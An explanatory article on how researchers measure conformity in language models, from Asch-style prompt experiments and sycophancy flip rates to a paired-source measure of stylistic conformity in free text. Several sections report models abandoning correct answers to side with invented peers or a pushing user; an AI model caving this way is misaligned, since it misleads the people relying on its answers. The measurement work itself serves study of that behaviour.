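# Measuring stylistic conformity in the free-text output of language models

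## How conformity in language models is tested

In research on language models, conformity is a change in a model's output toward a source, caused by exposure to that source. A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, continuing from a text it receives, called the prompt. The source may be the user, a group of people or models whose answers appear in the prompt, or some other body of text. Sometimes the model's position changes, so that it recommends something different. In stylistic conformity, the word choice, tone, length or structure changes while the content stays the same. Most tests detect only a changed position, so stylistic conformity is easy to miss.

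Practical concerns about conformity have also mostly been about positions. Developers let several models discuss a problem and settle on a joint answer, and a model that drops a correct answer because the others gave a wrong one removes much of the benefit of asking several. The tests developed to address this concern borrow heavily from one experiment with people.

### Asch's experiment

The experiment sets one person against a group that is plainly wrong. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated a male college student in a classroom with accomplices, usually seven to nine of them, and asked everyone which of three lines was as long as a fourth. They answered aloud in order of seating. The student sat second to last, so he heard nearly all the other answers before his turn. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices all named the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75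 to 1.75 inches. In the other six, they answered correctly to keep the group believable.

The 123 students in this position gave wrong answers in 36.8 percent of the critical rounds. Another 37 students, who judged the same lines without hearing anyone else's answer, erred 0.7 percent of the time. About a quarter of the 123 students never erred, while 27 percent erred in eight or more of the twelve critical rounds. Asch stressed the students' resistance as well as their yielding, since most answers were still correct. Being in a group did not by itself make the students less accurate, since they made three errors in 738 judgments when the group was right.

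The 36.8 percent figure would be weak evidence of conformity without the 37 students who judged alone, because the lines might have been hard to compare. A test of conformity in a language model needs the same comparison. The model does the same task with the source's text or answer in the prompt (the exposed condition) and without it (the unexposed condition).

### From the classroom to the prompt

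Running the experiment on a model takes very little equipment, because the experimenter can write the other participants' answers into the prompt. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the lines with factual and opinion questions. They tell the model that it is one of the participants in an experiment, state the question, and list the same answer from each of several invented participants, labelled "Participant 1", "Participant 2" and so on. The model then gives its own answer.

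Zhu and colleagues first put each question to the model with no participants listed. They kept only the factual questions it answered correctly, so that later wrong answers could not be explained by a lack of knowledge. Every model they tested shifted its answers toward the group's to some degree. They also ran a version in which the participants gave assorted wrong answers instead of agreeing. In the one model they checked this way, adding participants made little difference, so the shift came from the agreement rather than from the group conversation itself.

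Unlike Asch's students, language models have been trained on text that describes Asch's experiment and its results. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran a text version of the line task with five scripted accomplices. The prompt presented the task as a routine group exercise in one condition and named it as a replication of Asch in the other. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 0 percent of trials in the first condition and 83.3 percent in the second. Two Llama models conformed in under one percent of trials in both.

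That result does not refute the earlier one. Bose's task had an obvious answer, and harder questions probably leave more room for influence, since Zhu and colleagues found the most conformity in the subjects where the model was initially least accurate. But they also announced an experiment in their prompt, and it is unclear how much of their effect depends on the announcement.

### Two reasons to agree

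Participants in Asch's line-judging experiments may go along with the group for different reasons. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality. If eight people name line two, a participant may suspect that their own eyes are at fault. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, as when a participant sees which line is right but goes along with the group to avoid looking foolish. The two usually occur together.

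To separate informational from normative influence, Deutsch and Gerard varied whether subjects gave their answers publicly or anonymously. Some subjects sat face to face with three accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and watched lights that supposedly showed what the rest had chosen. Over 24 rounds with a wrong majority, the face-to-face subjects made 7.08 errors on average and the anonymous ones 5.92. When anonymous subjects belonged to a team competing for theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47. Each condition had only 13 to 15 subjects, but the differences are in the direction the theory predicts. Even the anonymous subjects made more errors than people who judge alone, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed to informational influence. They compared this to someone revising a judgment because a reliable computing machine gives a different answer, which is a response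 to information and hardly to a norm.

When conformity is tested in a language model, the model takes the place of the human participant. Informational influence carries over easily, since other answers in the prompt may be evidence about the right one. Normative influence is harder to carry over. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, point out that the accomplices in such a prompt are lines of text that cannot respond, so they cannot approve of the model, mock it or exclude it. They suggest that the model may have an "emulated stake", meaning that it acts as though agreement mattered because it learned from the writing of people for whom it did.

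Experimenters can test for conformity by changing a sentence in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had models vote on whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. The prompt assigned the model one preference and its peers the other. Four of six models sided with the peers more often when the prompt described the ballot as named instead of secret. A fifth, gpt-5.1, did so once the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. The sixth did not respond to any of the cues, including the information that the peers had inspected the room.

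For most of these models, the output depends on what the prompt says about being watched and judged, much as human behaviour depends on actually being watched and judged. The word "normative" is an analogy here, because no review took place and no colleague saw a ballot. Papers also use the word differently, so two that both report normative conformity may have measured different things. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, apply it to cases in which a model adopts a word it never produced unprompted, with no mention of an audience, and they say they mean it as a label.

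### One answer is one draw

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random, so two answers to the same question may differ by chance alone. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, therefore treat a single response as one draw from a distribution. They fix the prompt and settings, run the task many times in fresh sessions, and tally the responses. Then they change the prompt, repeat the runs, and compare the two tallies.

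In one item from Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, the model had to complete a sentence about a boy who felt a deep sense of something despite a warm welcome from his new classmates. The options were "loneliness", "isolation" and two fillers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol picked "isolation" in 41 percent of about a hundred runs when the prompt included no other answers, and every time when the prompt included five invented participants who all answered "isolation".

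If an experimenter had run each condition only once, the model would have said "isolation" both times in 41 percent of tests, and the influence would have gone unnoticed. Even if the participants had no effect, about 24 percent of tests (0.59 × 0.41) would have appeared to show conformity, because the model would have given another answer the first time and "isolation" the second.

Conformity is therefore a difference between two conditions, and no single answer can display it. If *p* is the probability that a response has some feature, the quantity of interest is

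*p*(exposed) − *p*(unexposed),

which in this case comes to 100 − 41 = 59 percentage points. Any feature will do, provided someone can recognise it in a response: a chosen word, a recommendation, a bulleted list. Both probabilities are estimates from a limited number of runs, so a gap of a few points may itself be chance.

Experimenters can also remove most of the randomness from a model's output. Zhu and colleagues did so by always taking the most probable continuation. The answers then repeat reliably, but the test misses any change in probabilities that leaves the same continuation on top. A word's probability could rise from 5 to 45 percent without affecting the output, as long as another word remained more probable.

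### Fixed options and free text

How conformity is scored depends on the answer format. In a fixed-option test, the model picks from listed answers or points on a scale, and scoring is easy because two answers either match or don't. In a free-text test, the model writes its own response, and two long responses will rarely match word for word. Researchers therefore have to decide which features to look for or which responses to group together, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that this step needs its own validation.

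Researchers score free text in three ways.

- Text statistics are quantities that a program computes from the words, such as the length of a reply. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used them on real English conversations with ChatGPT and found that the model matched its users' function words (articles, pronouns, prepositions and the like) at about twice the rate at which users matched the model's.
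- Human raters read the responses and judge them, for example by saying which of two sounds more formal. They can hear a tone that no word count captures, but they are slow and they disagree with one another.
- A judge model is a language model with instructions to label or score another model's output. The practice is already common, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate (2025)* notes that many popular benchmarks use it, for instance to decide whether 1.5 and 3/2 are the same answer.

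### An example: the washing machine

An invented example shows why the choice of format matters. Someone asks a model whether to repair or replace a nine-year-old washing machine that has broken down. The repair would cost 180 euros and a new machine 540. The model has to write a few lines of advice.

In the unexposed condition the prompt contains only the question. In the exposed conditions it also contains three replies from other advisers, and all three make the same points: repair it, the repair costs a third of the price of a new machine, ask for a guarantee on the part. Only the manner varies. One exposed condition presents the replies as clipped business bullets, the other as chatty prose. The model's advice might then look like this:

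| The prompt contains | The model's advice | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | I would repair it. The repair costs a third of the price of a new machine. Ask for a guarantee on the part. | Repair |
| The question and three replies in business bullets | • Repair. • Cost: one third of replacement. • Action: obtain guarantee on part. | Repair |
| The question and three chatty replies | Oh, I'd definitely get it fixed! You'd only pay a third of what a new one costs, and do ask them for a guarantee on that part, just in case. | Repair |

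A fixed-option test with the choices "repair" and "replace" would record the same answer all three times and detect no conformity, even though anyone reading the advice could see that it had changed.

Three texts are only three samples. Suppose instead that the model writes a hundred replies in each condition and recommends repair in 95 of each hundred. Bullets appear in 20 of the unexposed replies, 85 of those that follow the business bullets, and 3 of those that follow the chatty prose. The recommendation rate is the same in all three conditions, but compared with the unexposed replies, bullet use is 65 percentage points higher after the business bullets and 17 points lower after the chatty prose. The unexposed replies are a necessary baseline because, if 85 of them also had bullets, the 85 after the business bullets would not be a sign of conformity.

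The numbers are made up, but the behaviour is plausible. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that open models adapted to the style of the preceding conversation, almost always more than a random control and in many cases more than people do.

*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network (2026)* describes a test with a similar aim, in which neutral and biased agents, all running on the same Llama model, discuss a topic over several rounds. Each agent gives a numeric opinion and a written justification, and the test checks whether neutral agents pick up the biased agents' tone even if their numbers stay moderate. It compares the justifications using sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A rise in similarity could therefore come from borrowed arguments as easily as from borrowed tone. In the washing-machine case, both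 sets of replies make the same arguments, so manner is the only thing the model could have picked up from one set but not the other.

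## What fixed-option tests measure

A fixed-option test measures conformity by counting the differences between a model's answers in the unexposed and exposed conditions. The result depends on which differences the experimenter counts and what total they divide by.

### Counting changed answers

The simplest count covers correct answers that a model gives up. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, put 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions to a model, first alone and then after six invented agents had all given the same wrong answer. They define

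conformity rate = (questions right alone but wrong after the group speaks) ÷ (questions right alone).

A model that gets 200 questions right alone, then gets 50 of those wrong after the group speaks, has a rate of 25 percent. The calculation excludes questions it missed at the start. The rate was 24.4 percent for GPT-4o, 39.7 percent for the largest Gemma 2 model and 10.0 percent for the largest Llama 3.1 model. These models date from 2024, so their rates are mostly of historical interest, but later tests use close variants of the formula.

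Weng's formula counts any wrong answer as conformity, including one that nobody in the group gave. Zhu and colleagues had used a narrower measure in one of the first adaptations of Asch's experiment to language models. Their conformity level is the share of answers that match the group's, and their resistance level is the share that match the model's original answer. On two of their datasets, a noticeable share of answers matched neither, and Weng's formula would have counted these as conformity.

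When a model changes its answer, the option it switches to is also evidence of why it changed. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 models on MMLU, a collection of 14,042 four-option exam questions. When four invented peers agreed on a wrong option, the models adopted it on 22.8 percent of the questions they had answered correctly alone. When the models abandoned a correct answer, they switched to the peers' option 83.6 percent of the time. Hussain and Nielbo had in effect picked that option at random from the three wrong ones, so a model that changed its answers for unrelated reasons would have matched the peers about a third of the time.

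Weng and colleagues also apply their formula where it fits badly. In one version, the agents give wrong answers for several rounds and then the right answer in the last. The average rate across five models was 47.2 percent, twice the 23.5 percent found when the group was simply wrong. They attribute the higher rate to distrust built up in the earlier rounds. But a model that errs in the last round has moved away from the group's current answer, which is hard to call conformity.

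Most papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user, use fixed-option tests. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) separates conformity from other changes of answer. It sorts each pair of answers by whether the model was right before, whether it was right after, and whether the opinion in the prompt was right, which gives four separate flip rates. For example, a model that drops a right answer after reading a right opinion has flipped without conforming.

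### Measuring a shift in probability

All these rates are based only on whether each answer flips. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou instead used repeated runs to measure how far a model's probabilities moved. They tested six frontier models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on ten sentences with a missing word.

Each model first filled each blank freely 100 times. Any word that appeared in at least five of those replies counted as one of the model's own words. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, at three distances in meaning from its most frequent word. For a sentence about hikers hoping for a "breathtaking" view, the near word was "astonishing", the medium word "impressive" and the far word "obstructed".

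In the fixed-option test that followed, the model saw the sentence with four options, a pair of these words and two fillers, and chose one. It did this 100 times alone and 100 times each with groups of one, two, five and ten invented participants. Every participant gave the distractor, the word of the pair that the model had chosen less often alone. The conformity shift is the change in the distractor's share of answers when the group is present. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou shuffled the options but used the same hundred orders in every condition, so a habit of picking the first option could not produce a shift.

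| Word paired with the model's favourite | Mean shift with ten participants | Questions with a significant rise at some group size |
|---|---|---|
| Another of the model's own words | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| Near in meaning | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| Medium | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| Far in meaning | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

The mean shift for the model's own words was 22 points with one participant, grew until there were five, and barely changed between five and ten. With ten participants, the shift ranged across models from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

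The zero in the last row means that the models never followed the group to a far word. The far words are the closest equivalent here to the visibly wrong line that Asch's accomplices named. For example, an obstructed view would not motivate a hiker. The models did move readily between words that both made sense, which fits the earlier finding that conformity is greatest where a model is least sure of its answer.

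A shift can also be negative, away from the group's choice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to choose between "almost empty" and "almost deserted" to describe a gallery that had few visitors despite free entry. It chose "deserted" in 43 percent of runs when it answered alone, but in 2 percent after five participants had all chosen "deserted". Only two questions in the study showed a significant fall, and the data don't explain this one.

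### One shift worked from counts

GPT-6 Luna, one of the OpenAI models, had to choose between "loneliness" and "isolation" in the sentence about the boy at his new school. Alone, it chose "isolation" in 30 of 100 runs. After five participants had all answered "isolation", it did so in 72 of 100. The shift is therefore

0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42, or 42 percentage points.

Another two hundred runs would give slightly different counts. The standard error estimates how much the shift would typically vary for this reason. For two independent shares it is

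√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 100) ≈ 0.064.

The 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 29 to 55 points. The size of the shift is uncertain, but chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

With only one participant, the model chose "isolation" 35 times, a shift of 5 points with an interval from about −8 to 18. One participant may have had no effect or a fairly large one, and a hundred runs per condition are too few to tell which.

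The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the interval would take 400 runs per condition. Those runs would only make the estimate for this sentence more precise. The averages in the table would still be based on ten sentences of one kind.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's method also has a small bias, because it uses the same hundred solo runs to pick the distractor and to set its baseline. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two words. The word that comes second in a hundred runs will average about 46 appearances, so a fresh set of runs would show a rise of about 4 points even with no participants. The bias fades quickly when the model has a clear preference, and it is far too small to explain a shift of 42 points.

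### Reconsideration without a source

A narrow interval shows that a change is real, but not that the source caused it. In many tests the model gives an answer, reads other opinions, and then answers again. The second request alone may be enough to change the answer.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions independently, then kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question. In each case, the researchers had the copy answer again under separate conditions. In one, they asked it to reconsider without showing it anything new. In another, they also showed it the other four copies' answers.

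Models changed 46.85 percent of their answers when they could see their peers' answers, and 36.98 percent even when they were shown nothing new.

| | Kept its answer after seeing peers | Changed its answer after seeing peers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its answer when only asked to reconsider | 2,183 | 1,094 |
| Changed its answer when only asked to reconsider | 581 | 1,342 |

More than half of the 2,436 changes in the right-hand column came from cases where the model also changed its answer without peers. Hao and colleagues use the term strict conformity only for the 960 cases where the model kept its answer on reconsideration and then switched to one that a peer had given. In the other 134 cases in the top right cell, the model switched to an answer that no peer had given.

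The strict conformity rate is 960 out of the 3,277 cases in the top row, or 29.3 percent. The 46.85 percent figure is a share of all 5,200 cases, so the comparable figure for strict conformity is 18.5 percent. Subtracting one flip rate from the other gives only 9.9 points, because it also subtracts the 581 cases in which the model changed its answer when left alone but kept it after seeing its peers' answers.

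None of these figures is the true amount of conformity. GPT-4o's answers to such questions are inconsistent even at its least random setting. On a second dataset, repeated calls with an identical prompt disagreed in 22.4 percent of comparisons, so some of the 960 cases may be chance changes that happened to match a peer's answer. The strict definition also leaves out copies that changed on reconsideration, though some of them may have been following their peers when they changed in the other condition. The test used questions on which the copies already disagreed, so the rates would probably be lower on an ordinary set.

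The control rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. On the second dataset, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7 percent when asked to "reconsider". Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent of its answers when asked to reconsider and 48 percent when it also saw its peers' answers, so subtracting the first rate from the second would suggest negative conformity for this model.

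Tests with users instead of peers have the same difficulty. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a small Llama model abandoned 32.8 percent of its answers when the user stated a wrong opinion and 38.6 percent when the user objected without offering an alternative it could adopt. But two other small models changed far less under such an objection, one of them in under one percent of cases, so the difficulty varies by model.

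The cleanest control removes only the source's contribution. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replay a conversation in which the model has already answered, with and without the sentence in which the user pushes back. Every other character stays the same, including the request to answer again. The effect of the sentence is the difference in how often the model changes its answer. Without this control, changes that the model makes even when the user doesn't push back would count as conformity. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate of such changes reached 26 percent on the longer arithmetic problems.

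### Certain and uncertain answers

Even when the source did cause a change, the change may reflect weak knowledge more than deference. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, introduce a procedure called MUSE to separate the two. They first run each question 100 times with no pushback (50 times for GPT-5.4) and measure how widely the answers spread, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*),

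where *p*(*a*) is the share of runs in which the model chose option *a*. If all the runs agree, *H* is 0 and the model counts as certain. If they split evenly between two options, *H* is 1.

Guo and colleagues let the model choose among four options, then suggest a fifth that is always wrong and ask it to choose between its original answer and the new one. On economics questions, Mistral Small 3.2 switched 19.8 percent of the time overall, 13.5 percent when it had been certain and 40.9 percent when it had been uncertain. These figures imply that it was uncertain on about 23 percent of the questions, and that slightly more than half of its switches came from questions on which it was certain.

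The gap varies widely between models and subjects. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.0 percent when certain to 77.2 percent when uncertain on the economics questions. Olmo 3.1 showed almost no difference on business questions, with 4.9 and 4.6 percent.

This control serves a different purpose from a request to reconsider. A change of answer caused by reconsideration alone is not conformity. An uncertain model does conform when it adopts a suggestion it would not otherwise have reached, and the cause resembles informational influence in people. Guo and colleagues call switches under certainty "pure sycophancy" and liken them to normative influence. Their data do not establish this, because their second prompt also tells the model to re-evaluate the question, and no condition isolates the effect of that instruction. Also, a model that gives the same answer a hundred times could still have up to about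 a 3 percent chance of giving a different one.

Huang and Zhang combine both controls. They had models judge whether the actions in short moral vignettes were wrong or acceptable. They drew 21 answers per vignette to measure how consistently a model answered, and compared each replay with an identical one with the sentence deleted. When all 21 answers had agreed, a fairly confident opposing opinion still raised Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate by 17.5 points. On the ten vignettes where its answers had been most divided, the increase was 91.7 points. A model's average score therefore depends heavily on how many hard questions the test contains.

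Multiple-choice tests, where some correct answers are lucky guesses, allow a check that takes less work. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses account for roughly 12 percent of the correct MMLU answers in their study. They separately examined the correct answers that the model kept when one peer gave a wrong answer, assuming it probably knew those. When four peers gave a wrong answer, the model changed 14.7 percent of these answers, compared with 73.4 percent of the rest. Guessing inflates the overall rate of 22.8 percent, but a good deal of conformity remains without it.

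### Other differences between the prompts

Exact scoring does not show which difference mattered when two exposed conditions differ in more than one respect. SycEval, an earlier benchmark, found that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than afterwards, and attributed this to the timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the milder early objections named the user's preferred answer and the milder late ones did not, so they wrote late objections that did. Across five combinations of model and task, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 49 points. When both early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations.

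Huang and Zhang also found that conformity depends on what the user says. They ranked ten models by how much an opposing opinion moved them and again by how much a bare challenge did. The two rankings were almost unrelated. GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points under a fairly confident opinion and 4.7 under a hedged challenge, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. A claim that one model conforms more than another therefore needs to specify the kind of pressure.

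The answer options can also introduce error. Huang and Zhang asked some questions in two forms, whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one. Under pressure, several models shifted toward "no" in both forms, in one case by 26 points. In a test with only one form, part of that shift would look like a change of verdict.

### Where the precision comes from

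Fixed-option tests are precise partly because a program can score every reply exactly and in the same way. No rater has to interpret the replies, so two laboratories that score the same transcripts will get the same rate, and disagreement between raters adds no error.

The experimenter also knows every possible outcome in advance. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's design called for 198,000 answers to fixed-option questions, and all but 24 named one of the four options. The models chose a filler, rather than a word from the pair being compared, only 583 times. Nearly every answer the distractor gained was one the other word of the pair lost, so a single number describes almost the whole change. Because the options are known, the experimenter can calculate the result expected by chance, such as the one-in-three match with the peers' option in Hussain and Nielbo's test.

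Short answers and automatic scoring make tests easy to repeat many times, which reduces the standard error. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 models on nine tasks and could detect quite small effects. When seven peers gave the same wrong answer, the models followed them in 13.3 percent of trials. The rate rose to 16.4 percent when the prompt assigned the model and its peers to the same meaningless colour group, and fell to 4.2 percent when it assigned them to different groups. A test with a few dozen hand-scored replies could not detect a difference of three points.

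Attribution comes from the experimental design rather than the fixed options. The design includes deleting a sentence from the prompt, asking the model to reconsider without giving a reason, and repeating runs to reveal uncertainty. An experimenter can use all three methods when the model writes free text.

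## What counts as stylistic conformity

Free text has no listed options to match, so an experimenter has to compare whole responses with the source, usually using a similarity score. But a high score doesn't establish conformity. The texts may be alike because they answer the same question, or because the model always writes that way.

### A definition built on paired sources

Suppose that two sources, A and B, say the same thing in different styles. A model answers one question many times with A in the prompt and many times with B in the prompt. Its conformity toward A is

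*C*(A) = (mean similarity to A of responses written after A) − (mean similarity to A of responses written after B).

In the washing-machine example, A could be the three business replies and B the three chatty ones. The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 1 and measure only similarity in style.

| The prompt contains | Mean similarity to the business replies | Mean similarity to the chatty replies |
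|---|---|---|
| The question and the business replies | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| The question and the chatty replies | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| The question only | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Conformity toward the business replies is 0.71 − 0.62 = 0.09, and conformity toward the chatty replies is 0.58 − 0.44 = 0.14. Both subtractions run down a column. Subtracting along a row would be misleading because the model's advice is already 0.18 closer to the business replies than to the chatty ones when the prompt contains only the question. That gap is 0.27 after the business replies.

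A difference of 0.09 is hard to interpret without knowing what a large difference would be on the same scale. The experimenter could ask a person to write new advice in each style and score both sets against the business replies. If the person's business-style advice averaged 0.83 and the chatty advice 0.47, a complete change of style would correspond to a difference of 0.36, and the model's difference would be a quarter of that.

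The formula is original here, but it follows a design from research on structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure that one has just read or heard. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, wrote pairs of sentences such as "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker" and "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken", which have the same content and differ in structure. They then took a target sentence with the first of these structures, such as "The guest threw the pot to the lady", and calculated

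log *P*(target | sentence with the same structure) − log *P*(target | sentence with the other structure),

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the target after the earlier sentence. A positive result means that the target became more probable after a sentence built the same way, and the models they tested did show this effect.

Earlier researchers compared the effect of one sentence on two different targets, which mixes up priming with how probable each target already was. Sinclair and colleagues kept the target the same and changed only the sentence before it. In the formula for conformity, the business replies serve as the fixed target.

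Sinclair's models only scored sentences supplied by the researchers. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) used a similar comparison on text that the model wrote. ChatGPT completed a sentence whose opening steered it toward one structure, and it tended to repeat that structure when it completed the next sentence. This is weak evidence of conformity, because the structure came from ChatGPT's own completion and not from another writer.

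The two directions may give different results. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) confirmed Sinclair's finding that models often adopt one of two alternative structures more readily than the other. Experimenters should therefore report both differences, which also helps distinguish conformity from other changes in style. If the chatty replies merely made the model ramble, its advice would become less similar to both the business replies and the chatty ones. Measured conformity would then be positive toward the business replies but negative toward the chatty ones.

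### Requested and expected styles

Sometimes the user asks for a style. If someone writes a long, chatty message and ends it with "bullets only, please", the answer should look nothing like the message. The model is then following an instruction rather than matching how the user writes. In a paired test, the request has to appear in both prompts or in neither, because otherwise the prompts differ in content as well as style.

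Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, tested whether a model adapts to its partner without being asked. They set up 17 versions of GPT-4o, each instructed to write in its own way, and paired them for conversations about what makes a good day. They took the grammatical structures from the second half of each conversation and checked whether the partner had used them in the first half. For comparison, they ran the same check against a speaker from an unrelated conversation.

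For a structure of average frequency, the odds of a match were about 22 percent higher with the real partner in the model conversations, and about 26 percent higher in telephone calls between people. All the model conversations were on one topic, so a shared topic can't explain the model's result.

Genre is harder to separate from influence. A letter of condolence will be gentle whatever else the prompt contains, so the effect of genre raises both averages in the formula and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But a source may also reveal which genre the reader wants. For example, three replies in clipped bullets suggest that the person asking would like a memo. A model that writes bullets for this reason conforms under the definition, since the replies caused the change. An experimenter who wants to exclude this effect can state the genre in every prompt, such as a text message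 to a friend, and see how much of the difference remains.

### Movement toward the source

Two writers can become more alike even though neither is adapting to the other. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, divided conversations into eight phases and checked whether the gap between the two speakers' sentence complexity shrank. The more frequent pattern was that one speaker's sentences became simpler while the other's became more complex. In other conversations both speakers' sentences became simpler, perhaps only because people wind down toward the end.

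To rule out chance, Wang and colleagues shuffled the turns within each conversation at least a thousand times and compared the results with the real order. A drift shared by both speakers could still explain any convergence, because shuffling removes the drift as well as any influence of one speaker on the other. Wang and colleagues found no significant convergence on any single measure of complexity in conversations between people and language models.

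In a second experiment, Kandra and colleagues followed one pair of GPT-4o personas through 506 conversations and found that their distributions of sentence structures became steadily more similar. This may have been drift, with both personas slipping back toward the default style of the model they shared. The researchers' comparison with unrelated conversations guards against mistaking drift for conformity, since a speaker who drifts toward the default becomes more like strangers as well as the partner.

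The hardest case for the formula is a model whose default style already matches the source. Suppose the advice written after the question alone had scored 0.71 against the business replies, the same as the advice written after reading them. The formula would still give 0.09, but the whole difference would come from the chatty replies drawing the model away from its usual style. An unexposed condition is therefore still necessary. With the scores in the table, 0.06 of the 0.09 is movement toward the business replies after reading them, and the other 0.03 is movement away from them after reading the chatty ones.

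Comparison with an unexposed condition can't detect conformity in a model that already writes like the source, because the model has no room to move closer. *Limitations of difference-in-difference for measuring convergence* (Sanker and Cohen Priva, 2019) examines the same problem in speech research, where a common method compares how far a speaker is from a conversation partner before and after exposure. A speaker who starts at exactly the partner's pitch can only move away, so ordinary variation looks like divergence. A speaker who happens to start unusually high will probably come down anyway, which looks like convergence if the partner's pitch is average. Experimenters can avoid much of this with language models by choosing two sources that both differ from the model's default, preferably in opposite directions.

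### Copied phrases and necessary terms

A model that copies a sentence from a source will score as very similar to it without necessarily adopting its style. Kandra and colleagues removed structures that matched word for word. Shared words can also inflate measures that seem to capture only structure. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* reports that ChatGPT's tendency to repeat a structure was stronger when the two sentences had the same verb.

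In the washing-machine example, the experimenter could score the advice against business replies that the model never saw, such as replies about a broken bicycle. Copied phrases about guarantees and replacement costs would then add little to the score, while bullets and clipped sentences would still count.

A model may repeat a technical term for reasons other than style. One adviser might write "drum bearing" and another "the part that lets the drum turn". A model that writes "drum bearing" after reading the first adviser may be adopting that adviser's style, or it may be using the only name the reader has met, to avoid confusion. The term is also more exact, so the advisers did not say quite the same thing. A sensible rule is to count a word as style only if another wording would have told the reader as much. Where no such wording exists, both sources should contain the term.

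The model's answers may differ in content even when the sources do not. If the model recommended a new machine more often after the chatty replies, its advice would probably become less similar to the business replies for reasons unrelated to style. In the example, it recommends repair in 95 of 100 replies under every condition, which reduces this concern, but it could still give different reasons. The safest comparison uses only replies that make the same points.

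### Agreement and sycophancy

A model's style and stance can change independently. Suppose the three business replies had all recommended a new machine. A model that adopted their recommendation but kept its usual prose would have conformed only in stance. If it still recommended repair but switched to bullet points, it would have conformed only in style.

Sycophancy is narrower than stylistic conformity in one respect: it concerns only the user, whereas a model can conform to any source, including a group of advisers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) describes sycophancy as aligning too closely with a user's beliefs or framing, until the model simply agrees. Sycophancy also doesn't require a similar style. A model that answers a curt, badly argued complaint with warm praise is sycophantic, though its style is nothing like the user's. Another might adopt a user's slang while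 telling them that they are wrong, which is stylistic conformity without sycophancy. The two overlap when matching the user's tone is a form of flattery, but a measure of tone can't identify those cases.

### Similarity without exposure

Homogeneity is similarity among outputs, whatever caused it. Dhingra argues that it is neither good nor bad in itself. People want the same answer every time to a factual question and a variety of answers when they brainstorm. Conformity can produce homogeneity, but models can also produce similar outputs without being shown one another's.

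Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, then compared the responses using sentence embeddings. For each pair of different models, the average similarity between their responses was between 0.71 and 0.82. Some responses shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a collection of phone cases.

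No model had another's response in its prompt, so this is homogeneity, not conformity. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data, or that some may have trained on text that other models wrote. In the second case, one model would have influenced another during training, and comparing prompts with and without the source would not detect that influence.

The study also includes 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each example. In 18,750 of them, people rated the quality of a single response from 1 to 5. In the other 12,500, they said which of two responses was better. People's preferences often differed a good deal on the same example. But nobody rated how alike the responses were, so these judgments do not confirm the similarity scores.

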